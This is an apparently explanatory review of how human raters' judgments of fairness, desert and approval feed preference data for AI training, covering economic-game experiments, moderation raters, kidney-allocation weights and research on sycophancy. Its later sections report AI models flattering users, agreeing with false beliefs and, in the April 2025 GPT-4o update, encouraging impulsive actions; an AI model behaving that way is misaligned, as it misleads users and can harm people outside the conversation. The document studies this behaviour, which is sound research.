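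*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) then reported five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's account, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. In all five, people changed their behaviour to train the AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit from it. Two of the experiments described in GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* have the same design as the pair from 2023. The 2023 and 2024 publications may therefore share data, so it would be a mistake to count their experiments as seven separate confirmations.

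One of the five experiments tested whether participants behaved better because they felt watched. The webcam icon might have suggested an observer, so the researchers removed it from the training group's screen. Participants still gave up money to make the AI fairer.

The researchers also invited people back after two or three days and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one in the first session, which lasted only about five minutes, kept playing the same way. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as habit, but people may also have wanted to be consistent, or the first session may have changed which offers they found acceptable. Any of these explanations would give developers reason to worry, because a short spell of labelling might alter the preferences the labels are meant to record.

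*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three experiments that reversed the incentives. The AI would learn how to respond to offers, which either the participants themselves or other people would later make to it. Accepting low offers would earn participants money immediately and also teach the AI to accept them. A participant who planned to offer the AI $2 and keep $8 therefore had a financial incentive to accept low offers during training.

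Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. The researchers infer that people who train an AI rely more on intuition than on working out which choices would earn the most money. That is plausible, but it assumes that a person could deliberate only about maximising money. Someone could make the same choices after thinking carefully, deciding that an AI ought to refuse unfair offers, and accepting the loss.

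### Why people reject more when an AI is learning

The simplest selfish explanation for rejecting unfair offers is that people want better offers later. This fits the first experiment of 2023, where participants expected to face the AI they had trained and could win three times as large a share of their earnings in the follow-up session. It does not explain why people who would never meet the AI rejected just as many unfair offers, or why people rejected offers in the 2025 experiments, where doing so worked against later earnings. Participants who trained an AI for others may still have had a selfish motive if they assumed that others were training one for them and expected to benefit in return. Treiman and colleagues suggest testing this by telling people that there will be no second session.

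Punishment explains why people reject low offers at all, but it explains the difference between groups less well, because the control group saw the same range of offers and could punish proposers just as easily. Punishment could account for the extra rejections only if the mention of training made people angrier or gave them another reason to punish. It could have given them another reason, since punishing a proposer is also a way to teach the proposer.

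If punishment were the main motive, people might reject fewer offers from a machine, which can't be greedy in the way a person can. Most earlier studies found that people accept more unfair offers from an AI, but participants in both 2023 experiments treated human and AI proposers much alike. The researchers suspect that the plain silhouettes on the screen provoked little feeling about either. Evidence from other studies is mixed too. In the five games of *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, which included an ultimatum game, people facing an AI made choices that led to lower payoffs than the choices of people facing a human.

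An experiment can separate punishment from a dislike of unequal shares by keeping the shares fixed and varying the proposer's options. *There's Something about a Fair Split* describes an experiment in which 50 responders repeatedly received an offer to split ten units 8 to 2. The alternative to that offer was an equal split, 10 to 0, 2 to 8 or another 8 to 2, and either the human proposer or a computer chose the offer. A responder who cares only about shares should treat every 8-to-2 offer alike. The experimenters conclude that the proposer's intention affects how much the alternatives matter, so responders also judge how a split came about. The Treiman experiments did not vary the alternatives in this way.

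Most of the results, including the equal rates of rejection for self and for others, fit the explanation that participants were trying to teach the AI to be fair. But the researchers did not ask participants about their motives, according to WashU, and Kool doubts that they were thinking about the future. He suggests that the task may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that participants "could just be taking the easy way out". The behaviour also persisted after training ended, which suggests that it was less calculated than an attempt to teach the AI.

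There is good evidence that mentioning training makes people reject more unfair offers. The evidence weighs against the idea that they do so mainly in the hope of better offers later, but it doesn't yet show whether they want to teach or are reacting automatically. It also doesn't establish that they value equality in general. According to *Ultimatum game* (2023), a theoretical paper on regret and fairness as reasons for rejection, people who reject low offers don't necessarily behave generously in other games.

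### From offers to comparisons

All these participants accepted or rejected money for themselves, and none of them rated chatbot answers. A responder's $\alpha$ measures how much they mind getting less than the other player, but a rater who compares plans for two strangers has no share in either plan.

Paid raters' circumstances also differ in ways that could strengthen the effect. They generally know that they are helping to train an AI, so they are more like the training groups than the control groups. They also lose nothing by choosing an answer that recommends equal shares. If the effect carries over, preference data would make people seem more attached to equal shares than they are when no AI is learning from them. This remains a conjecture until someone tests it on pairs of written answers, with some raters unaware that they are training an AI.

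The experiment in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) was closer to a preference comparison. One person in each pair chose 30 times between two ways of dividing points between the two of them, with 100 points worth one euro. An algorithm learned from these choices and then made one more on the person's behalf, which affected what both people earned. The options differed in their total, in how unequal they were and in who came out ahead, so the researchers could distinguish concern for the total from dislike of inequality.

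Telling some choosers that their choices would also train the algorithm for a future pair of strangers did not change how they chose, even when their own later earnings depended on how well the future pair did. When Klockmann and colleagues added a 50% chance that the chooser and the partner would swap those later earnings, choosers took the selfish option less often and the option with the larger total more often, even at their own expense. They also chose the generous option more often when it reduced inequality. The researchers calculate that a wish to maximise expected earnings cannot explain the size of the change.

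The chance of a swap resembles Harsanyi's test, in which people choose as though they might end up in anyone's position. It increased support for both equal shares and larger totals, so it elicited more than fairness judgments.

These results don't fit well with the Treiman experiments, where people were strict on behalf of strangers without any risk to themselves. The stakes may explain the difference, since generosity in this game could cost a chooser more than a few cents. Also, nobody makes an offer in this game, so the chooser has no one to punish. If that matters, punishment plays a larger part in the ultimatum results than the comparison with the control group suggests.

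### Fair treatment of online comments

Raters also judge fairness when there is nothing to divide. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) studied content moderation. They showed raters pairs of similar, often toxic comments that mentioned different groups, such as two religions, and asked how a moderator should treat one compared with the other. Raters could answer that deleting only one would be unfair, that deleting a particular one was more justifiable, or that deleting either one alone would be justifiable. The underlying principle is that like cases deserve like treatment, which is part of a fair procedure.

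The researchers chose 1,500 pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed strongly. They recruited 1,000 raters through two online platforms, and each rater judged 20 pairs, giving a personal view and guessing what the average American would think.

The table compares groups of raters by their odds of accepting different treatment of the two comments. A figure below 1 means that the group insisted on the same treatment more often than its comparison group.

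| Raters | Compared with | Personal view | Guess about the average American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 38 or over | Under 38 | 0.85 (p < 0.001) | 1.27 (p < 0.001) |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.81 (p < 0.001) | 0.68 (p < 0.001) |
| Republicans | Democrats | 1.10 (p = 0.07) | 1.13 (p = 0.004) |
| No high school diploma | Bachelor's degree or higher | 0.56 (p = 0.013) | 0.46 (p = 0.001) |
| High school diploma | Bachelor's degree or higher | 0.79 (p < 0.001) | 0.72 (p < 0.001) |

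Raters with less formal education were more likely to insist on like treatment. For example, if 30% of graduates accepted different treatment for a certain pair, about 25% of raters with a high school diploma would accept it (an odds ratio of 0.79), as would about 19% of those without one (an odds ratio of 0.56). Political independents insisted on like treatment more often than supporters of either party. The raters' gender, race and LGBTQ+ identity made no significant difference to their personal views.

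Older raters were more likely than younger ones to want equal treatment themselves, but less likely to think that the average American wanted it. (The paper's text reverses the difference in personal views, but the odds in its table support the direction given here.) Developers could therefore draw opposite conclusions about the same age groups, depending on whether they ask raters for their own view or the average American's.

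Raters' judgments also depended on which groups the comments mentioned. Raters were less willing to accept different treatment for pairs of comments that differed in gender than for pairs that differed in race (odds ratio 0.68). They disagreed most about pairs that crossed categories, such as a comment about Catholics and a similar one about women.

Lerner and colleagues then trained classifiers, models that sort items into categories, on each group's labels. This resembles training a reward model, except that the classifiers predict whether raters would want similar treatment. When the researchers tested them on the same mixed set of labels, accuracy differed significantly between classifiers trained on different groups, whether raters were grouped by gender, race or age. But a classifier trained on one group's labels did not usually predict that group best. For example, most classifiers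 predicted raters aged 38 or over more accurately, even when trained on younger raters' labels.

The researchers also combined the classifiers in a majority vote that gave each demographic group equal weight. For 9 of 24 narrower groups, such as white Democratic women aged 38 or over, the vote was significantly more accurate than a single classifier trained on all the labels. It was not significantly less accurate for any of the 24.

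These differences may be larger than a developer would find in ordinary data, because the researchers chose pairs that people disagree about. The classifiers were trained on the raters' guesses about the average American, because most of the older labels needed for training recorded only those guesses. Classifiers trained on the raters' personal views might have differed, and age is the clearest reason to expect this.

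## Desert: when raters favour those who worked for it or behaved well

Suppose the first person in plan A did five sixths of the work that produced the benefits. Plan A gives that person the same fraction of the benefits, 10 of the 12 units. A rater who picks A over plan B, which gives each person 5, may still be choosing the larger total or may think the first person earned the larger share, and the recorded label is the same in both cases.

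A rater who thinks the first person earned more is judging by desert, which is what someone ought to get because of what they did or contributed. Desert depends on the past, which equality of shares ignores. Need depends on what people lack, so if the second person requires 5 units to pay for medicine, a rater concerned with need picks B, however little that person worked. Desert and total benefit can also favour different options. If the second person did most of the work, a rater who judges by desert has reason to prefer B even though A has the larger total, because A gives the harder worker only 2.

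Raters who care about desert may disagree about what makes someone deserving. Someone with better tools or more money can contribute more without trying harder, so one rater may reward the amount contributed and another the amount relative to the person's means. Desert can also count against people, as when a responder in the ultimatum game rejects a low offer to punish the proposer's greed.

Two projects, from 2020 and 2022, trained or adjusted systems on people's choices between outcomes, not between written answers. One concerned what people contributed to a shared fund, and the other patients' past behaviour.

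### Votes on how to share a fund

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had people play an investment game in groups of four. In every round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. Each player privately decided how many coins to put into a shared fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among the players.

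The researchers started with three rules from political philosophy. The table shows the payouts under each rule if the richest player contributes 5 of 10 coins and the others each contribute all 4 of theirs, in which case the fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2.

| Rule | Pays according to | Richest player | Each other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Nothing (equal division) | 6.8 | 6.8 |
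| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Share of own coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

The libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules both reward contributions, but only the liberal egalitarian rule allows for how much each player had to give.

The rules also change what people contribute. Under equal division, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin they put in, so they end up with more if they contribute less. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richest player in the example finishes the round with 8.9 coins, including the 5 they kept, but would have had 10 if they had contributed nothing. In an experiment with 756 people, the richest player's contributions fell over time under equal division and rose under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, their contributions stayed flat when the other players had less.

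Koster and colleagues then trained an AI to design a rule that would win votes. Training it on live games would have cost too much, so they used records from about 4,000 earlier participants to build virtual players, neural networks that imitated how people contributed. They gave the virtual players a formula for voting:

$$P(\text{vote for rule 1 over rule 2}) = \sigma\big(1.4\,(R_1 - R_2)\big)$$

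$R$ is the player's payout from the fund divided by the coins they received, added up over the game. The formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with a known quantity in place of a learned score. In each round, the AI saw what each player had and contributed, then decided each player's share of the fund. Reinforcement learning adjusted those decisions to win as many simulated votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a tournament among the virtual players.

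New groups of people then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, without being told how either worked. They voted between the two, and their votes determined how likely each rule was to be used for another paid round.

| Rival to the AI's rule | Votes cast | Share for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 55% |
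| Rule trained on simulated profit-maximisers | 736 | 57% |

The AI's rule mostly followed the liberal egalitarian one, paying people according to the share of their own coins they contributed. But it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins. When the other three players had only 2 or 4 coins each, the AI's rule lost its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule, winning 47% of the votes, which is not reliably different from half.

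The AI designed a more popular rule than people did. The researchers trained 61 former players as referees for about an hour and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Voters preferred the AI's rule by 62% to 38%. The human referees responded less to contributions than the AI did, and especially gave too little to poorer players who had put in most of what they had.

In training, the formula for votes contains only the voter's own payout, so the virtual players' votes are not evidence that they wanted people to get what they deserved. A rule that rewards contributions can win their votes by keeping the fund large, and it will still look as if it was chosen because it rewards people who deserve it.

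Real voters were fairly similar. According to the supplement to Koster and colleagues' preprint, a player's own payout relative to their means was the only measured quantity that predicted votes in the comparisons with all four rival rules. Adding inequality or other players' payouts gave a worse fit. After voting, participants also said which rule was fairer, which would be better for everyone and which would be better for themselves. Answers about fairness predicted votes, but answers about personal gain predicted them far better, and the researchers describe voting as "mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested". Some participants may have called a rule fairer because they had just voted for it, and "fairer" could mean equal shares as easily as desert.

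The votes largely expressed what Harsanyi called personal preferences, so this experiment is weak evidence about how raters judge desert between strangers. It is better evidence that a system's behaviour can resemble a moral principle that few of the people it learned from were applying. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews the use of learned economic rules for auctions and taxes.

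### Choosing which patient gets a kidney

In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but medically incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm finds the largest set of transplants, and several sets may tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used people's judgments about patients to break the ties. The respondents had nothing to gain from their choices, so they were more like AI raters than the players in the investment game were.

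The researchers first asked 100 people which characteristics a policy for allocating kidneys "morally ought to take into account" and which it ought not. Age came up 80 times as something to consider, though the researchers had mentioned it as an example. Behaviour that affects health, such as diet and drug use, came up 53 times, general health 44 times, and a criminal record only 9 times.

Freedman and colleagues used the three most popular categories to create eight imaginary patients. Each was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Another 289 people chose between the patients in all 28 possible pairs.

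| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health | How often chosen | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | Healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | Healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
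| 70 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The weights come from the Bradley–Terry model, written in a different but equivalent way. If $p_i$ and $p_j$ are two patients' weights, the chance that a respondent chooses patient $i$ is

$$P(i \text{ chosen over } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

Each weight is $e^r$, where $r$ is the score in the earlier formula. The model therefore predicts that 91% of respondents would choose a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank over one who drank heavily, since 1/(1 + 0.103) is about 0.91.

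The gap between the first patient's weight of 1 and the second's 0.236 reflects how predictably people choose between the two. Respondents never compared different numbers of patients, so the weights don't mean that saving the first is worth more than saving four people like the second. Freedman and colleagues therefore had the algorithm first find the largest possible number of transplants, then search for the set with the highest total weight among those that reached this number.

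In 20 simulations of five years of daily matching, both versions of the algorithm matched about 62% of the patients who entered. Every kind of patient had about the same chance of a match without weights, but with them the most favoured kind was matched nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of this change was among patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type.

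The researchers also tried weights that kept the same order but fell in equal steps from 1 to 0.993, and the results barely changed. When weights only break ties, the order of the patients matters far more than the size of the gaps between their weights, so a slight preference among respondents can reduce a patient's chance of being chosen about as much as a strong one.

### Blame for drinking or doubt about the transplant

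Respondents who passed over heavy drinkers may have thought these patients brought the illness on themselves, which is a judgment of desert. They may also have expected heavy drinkers to die sooner after the transplant, which is a judgment of welfare. The weights are the same whichever reason respondents had.

Freedman and colleagues chose drinking because people can potentially control it and it can contribute to kidney disease. They specified drinking before diagnosis because patients who drink afterwards lose their place on the waiting list. This wording rules out only some of the medical reasons for favouring patients who drank less, since a respondent could still worry about a relapse or about damage already done.

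Respondents ranked a light drinker with cancer in remission above a heavy drinker with no other illness, at both ages. This would be good evidence that they blamed the heavy drinker if they considered the cancer more dangerous than the drinking, but nobody told them the prognosis for either. Freedman and colleagues recommend that people who set real priorities get expert advice on such questions.

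*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), a later study by some of the same researchers, listed how many decades of life each patient would gain separately from their past drinking, past serious crimes and number of dependent children. If two patients would gain the same number of decades, a preference for the lighter drinker can't be based on expected years of life, though it could still be based on expected quality of life or doubts about the forecast. A preference against someone with a criminal record is harder to explain medically, but a respondent might be thinking of future crimes. The study was designed to measure whether people's choices were stable, so it did not test which of these reasons they had.

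In *Should responsibility affect who gets a kidney?*, Chan, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of responsibility more directly. In two experiments, participants judged pairs of patients, only one of whom had a history of unhealthy behaviour. The researchers separated responsibility for the behaviour from responsibility for the disease, because a patient might choose to drink without being able to know that drinking could harm the kidneys.

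Participants considered patients less at fault if they had not known the risk. But whether a patient could have learned of the risk was a more reliable predictor of who participants thought should get the kidney than whether the patient knew of it. This is better evidence of desert than the drinking penalty in the 2020 study, because past access to health information has no obvious effect on how well a transplant will work. Participants also favoured patients who stopped the behaviour after diagnosis. Like the drinking penalty, that result is ambiguous, since stopping may earn credit and may also improve the patient's prospects.

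### Whether people choose the same patient again

A rater's choice is a poor guide to their standards if they would choose differently on another day. Boerstler and colleagues tested whether people's choices stay the same by asking them to choose between two kidney patients at a time, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the 60 pairs in each session appeared every time, with the patients and their characteristics in a new order. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in one study and 52 in another, after excluding those who answered fewer than half the questions.

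Stability here is the share of repeats in which a person made their own more common choice, so it can't fall below 50%. It was about 99% on pairs where nearly everyone agreed and between 86% and 90% on the pairs that divided people most. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study made the same choice every time on all six pairs.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. In the larger study, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair). They changed their minds more often when the two patients scored similarly under weights estimated from their other choices. This makes the weights harder to learn, because close calls are the most informative about how a person trades one characteristic against another.

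The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions on every possible pair. In the larger study, models of the same person on different days made the same prediction for 80% of pairs, while models of different people did so for 73%. Some of the mismatch comes from fitting each model to only 60 choices, because even models of an artificial respondent who always followed the same rules matched on just 89% of pairs. People therefore changed their standards somewhat from day to day, but less than the 80% match alone would imply.

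Repeating a question also shows why respondents split evenly. In one pair, an underweight patient would gain 10 years of life and had waited five years, while an obese patient would gain 20 years and had waited three. The underweight patient also had an elderly dependent, and the obese patient would be able to work longer hours. Respondents chose the underweight patient 53% of the time, but the average person made their usual choice in 86% of repeats. Someone choosing at random 20 times would make their more frequent choice about 59% of the time. Most of the split came from people consistently disagreeing with one another, which a single answer from each of them could not have shown.

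## Social approval: when raters favour what pleases or looks respectable

Suppose the person who would get 10 units under plan A tells a chatbot they have chosen A and asks for its opinion. One response calls the decision sensible. Another points out that the second person would get only 2 units. If the user is also the rater, they may pick the first response because they enjoy the praise.

Suppose a different rater is choosing for two strangers between plan A and plan B, which gives each person 5. The rater thinks A is better because its total is larger, but picks B because reviewers check the labels and equal shares look kinder. Both raters are responding to social approval, which here means either that a response pleases its reader or that a label makes the rater look respectable.

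A user who chooses a response because it congratulates them loses that reason if someone deletes the congratulations. The second rater's reason depends on who will see the label. Without reviewers, the same rater could choose A from the same two responses. The content still matters, since the rater has to recognise which answer looks respectable, but nobody can tell from the text whether the rater believed in equal shares or only wanted to appear to.

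### Agreement with users in preference labels

Much of the research on pleasing responses concerns sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, estimated how far raters reward it. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the response matched the user's views. The researchers then fitted this model to the raters' choices:

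$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if response A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature affects the choice when the other 22 are equal. The model resembles the Bradley–Terry model, with a weighted list of features in place of a learned score.

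Matching the user's views was consistently among the features that best predicted which response won, and truthfulness also helped a response win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. A model using all 23 features predicted 71.3% of the choices it had not seen, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. However, the link between agreement and winning is a correlation, and agreement may go together with some quality that GPT-4 didn't assess.

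Users are also often right, and a response should agree with them when they are. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge how far each response in three datasets agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The last column below leaves out pairs whose two responses agreed with the user equally.

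| Dataset | Comparisons | Winner agrees more | Equal | Loser agrees more | Winner agrees more, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference for agreement weak and argue that it is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This fits HH-RLHF, where the more agreeable response won 14.5 percentage points more often than it lost when users made valid factual claims, but only 3.4 points more often when they made invalid claims about morals or relationships.

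Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on pairs of responses, shows the opposite pattern, with a margin of 14.2 points for valid factual claims and 23.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal ones. Arena voters are real users, so an agreeable answer may flatter the person voting. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values, the margin for invalid moral claims was −2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the three projects put raters in different roles. The datasets also differ in their users, topics and responses, and, unlike Sharma's estimate, these margins don't control for other qualities.

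Raters may also like a gentle manner more than agreement. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark for sycophancy in personal advice, examined 1,404 requests for advice in three preference datasets. The preferred responses contained more emotional validation and indirect language than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the situation.

A vote for a sycophantic response can also be an honest mistake. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, then showed crowdworkers one response that agreed persuasively and another that corrected the user and explained why. Five people without internet access judged each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The crowdworkers hadn't written the prompts, so the agreeing response didn't flatter them, and those who chose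 it probably just found it convincing.

The preference model used to train Claude 2 made similar errors. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing response above the explained correction 45% of the time. It favoured the agreeing response over a correction with no explanation for 95% of all the misconceptions, so it may have been rewarding detail as much as agreement. The test was also demanding, because the researchers had used another preference model to pick each agreeing response as the best of 4,096 attempts.

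### Praise in personal advice

A response about a personal dispute often can't be checked against facts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, in which an AI model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. The paper appeared in *Science* in March 2026, after a 2025 preprint with fewer experiments.

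Researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose community had decided that the author was in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions. On the advice requests, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models endorsed it far more often. The models also sided with the author in 51% of the Reddit posts.

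Cheng and colleagues report that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. This figure appears to be an average of differences in percentage points, since the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The rate was zero because the researchers selected posts where the forum had condemned the poster. A different group of people would probably have sided with some of these posters, although the researchers report that their finding also holds against other baselines, including judgments from online workers.

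They then ran three preregistered experiments on how such responses affect people. In studies 2a and 2b, participants imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a response that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. In study 3, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of the endorsing response, in points on 1-to-7 scales.

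| Study | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| 2b | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| 3 | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

Willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologising, fell by between 10% and 28%. In the messages participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving response, but only 50% did after an endorsing one. Participants nevertheless trusted the endorsing AI more and were more willing to use it again. Telling them that a response came from an AI instead of a person lowered their opinion of its quality but didn't reduce its effect on their judgment.

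This is strong evidence that people can give higher ratings to a response that makes them less willing to put things right. As with the misled television shopper, satisfaction is a poor guide to whether the person benefited, but here the response may also harm someone outside the conversation. The endorsing responses were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A developer who received only the quality ratings would see no sign of any harm to that person.

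The ratings are less informative about why people liked the responses. The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so participants may have enjoyed the approval or resented the criticism. Participants rated single responses or conversations, while reward models usually learn from pairs of responses. Participants often described the sycophantic AI as "fair" or "objective". A rater who uses "fair" this way may be approving of a response that took their side, without judging how the two people in the dispute should be treated.

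### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

As the earlier example of plans A and B showed, training can exaggerate a majority preference among raters. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse prompts in which the user has a false belief, and divide the possible responses into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Only comparisons between an agreeing response $y_1$ and a correcting response $y_0$ can teach the reward model which kind to favour. Their measure of rater bias is the average log-odds that raters choose agreement:

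$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \text{ chosen over } y_0)}{P(y_0 \text{ chosen over } y_1)}\right]$$

If the choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and there is enough data, the reward model gives agreeing responses a higher average score exactly when $B$ is positive.

A reward model can reward correction more than agreement even when raters choose agreement more often. Suppose there are ten equally common pairs. In nine of them, raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time, which contributes log-odds of about 0.41 each. In the tenth, the agreeing response is so bad that raters choose it only 1% of the time, which contributes −4.60. Raters choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward model gives correction the higher reward on average.

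The next step is from the score to the policy. Let $A$ be 1 for a response that agrees with the false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. In the exact solution described earlier, where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting, the share of agreeing responses changes by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\; e^{r/\tau}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\tau}\big]}$$

Both quantities are calculated over the starting model's responses. The covariance is positive when agreement is more common among the responses to which training gives the most weight. If training is gentle, the change is approximately $p(1-p)\Delta/\tau$, where $p$ is the starting share of agreeing responses and $\Delta$ is how much higher they score on average. Gentle training therefore adds little sycophancy to a model that almost never agrees with false beliefs.

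Suppose raters prefer agreement to correction 62% of the time, which gives agreeing responses a score about 0.5 higher. If the starting model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, the trained model agrees 41% of the time at $\tau = 1$ and 84% of the time under stronger training at $\tau = 0.2$. The average score gap doesn't always predict whether training increases agreement, because rare responses with extremely high scores can change the outcome when training is strong.

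Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions with a user's mistaken belief added. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher on average and decreased on the others.

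This supports the account of how training amplifies a reward model's bias, but the experiment did not examine the raters whose choices trained those models. Shapira and colleagues propose two possible reasons for the bias. Raters may prefer a response that feels supportive, or they may share the user's mistake and choose the response they believe. Only the first involves social approval. They conjecture that raters who judge answers to their own prompts will produce more sycophantic reward models than independent raters, because people usually hold the beliefs they express in their prompts. The large margin for mistaken moral claims in Chatbot Arena is consistent with this, but nobody has isolated the effect.

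Sycophancy in a model can also have causes other than rater preferences. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning, which suggests that earlier training contributed. Some forms of sycophancy then increased during reinforcement learning. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points without further training.

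Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge. When the judge's rubric emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony, the model showed 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than when the rubric played them down. The researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved agreement in both directions. Still, an AI judge can reward approval-seeking answers even when no human rater has favoured them.

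### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the problem, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

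OpenAI published two accounts of GPT‑4o's sycophancy within a week. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributes the problem to a process that "focused too much on short-term feedback" and took too little account of how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. In it, OpenAI promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives a more complicated explanation. The update combined several changes, including to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single responses. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours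 agreeable responses.

A change in weights can have this effect even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose the main signal lowers the score of a flattering response by 1, while user feedback raises it by 2. With weights of 0.9 for the main signal and 0.1 for feedback, flattery lowers the combined score by 0.7. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, flattery raises it by 0.2. These numbers are illustrative, because neither account gives the real ones.

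Users' approval also affected the decision to release the update. Before launch, OpenAI tested it on a small number of users, and thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call" and said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch.

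OpenAI's account deserves some weight because the company had access to the training data and had reason to be embarrassed by the conclusion. But OpenAI calls the explanation an early assessment and gives no results from training the model with and without the feedback signal. The episode is reasonable evidence that users' ratings contributed to sycophancy, but much weaker evidence of how much.

### Labels that look respectable

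Social desirability bias is the tendency to give acceptable answers instead of accurate ones. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) looks for it in AI models that label text for social scientists, on tasks such as detecting hate speech and identifying emotions. It describes three patterns of error, which it calls leniency, overcorrection and neutrality, so the bias need not push labels in the same direction. The audit covers three small open models and no human raters.

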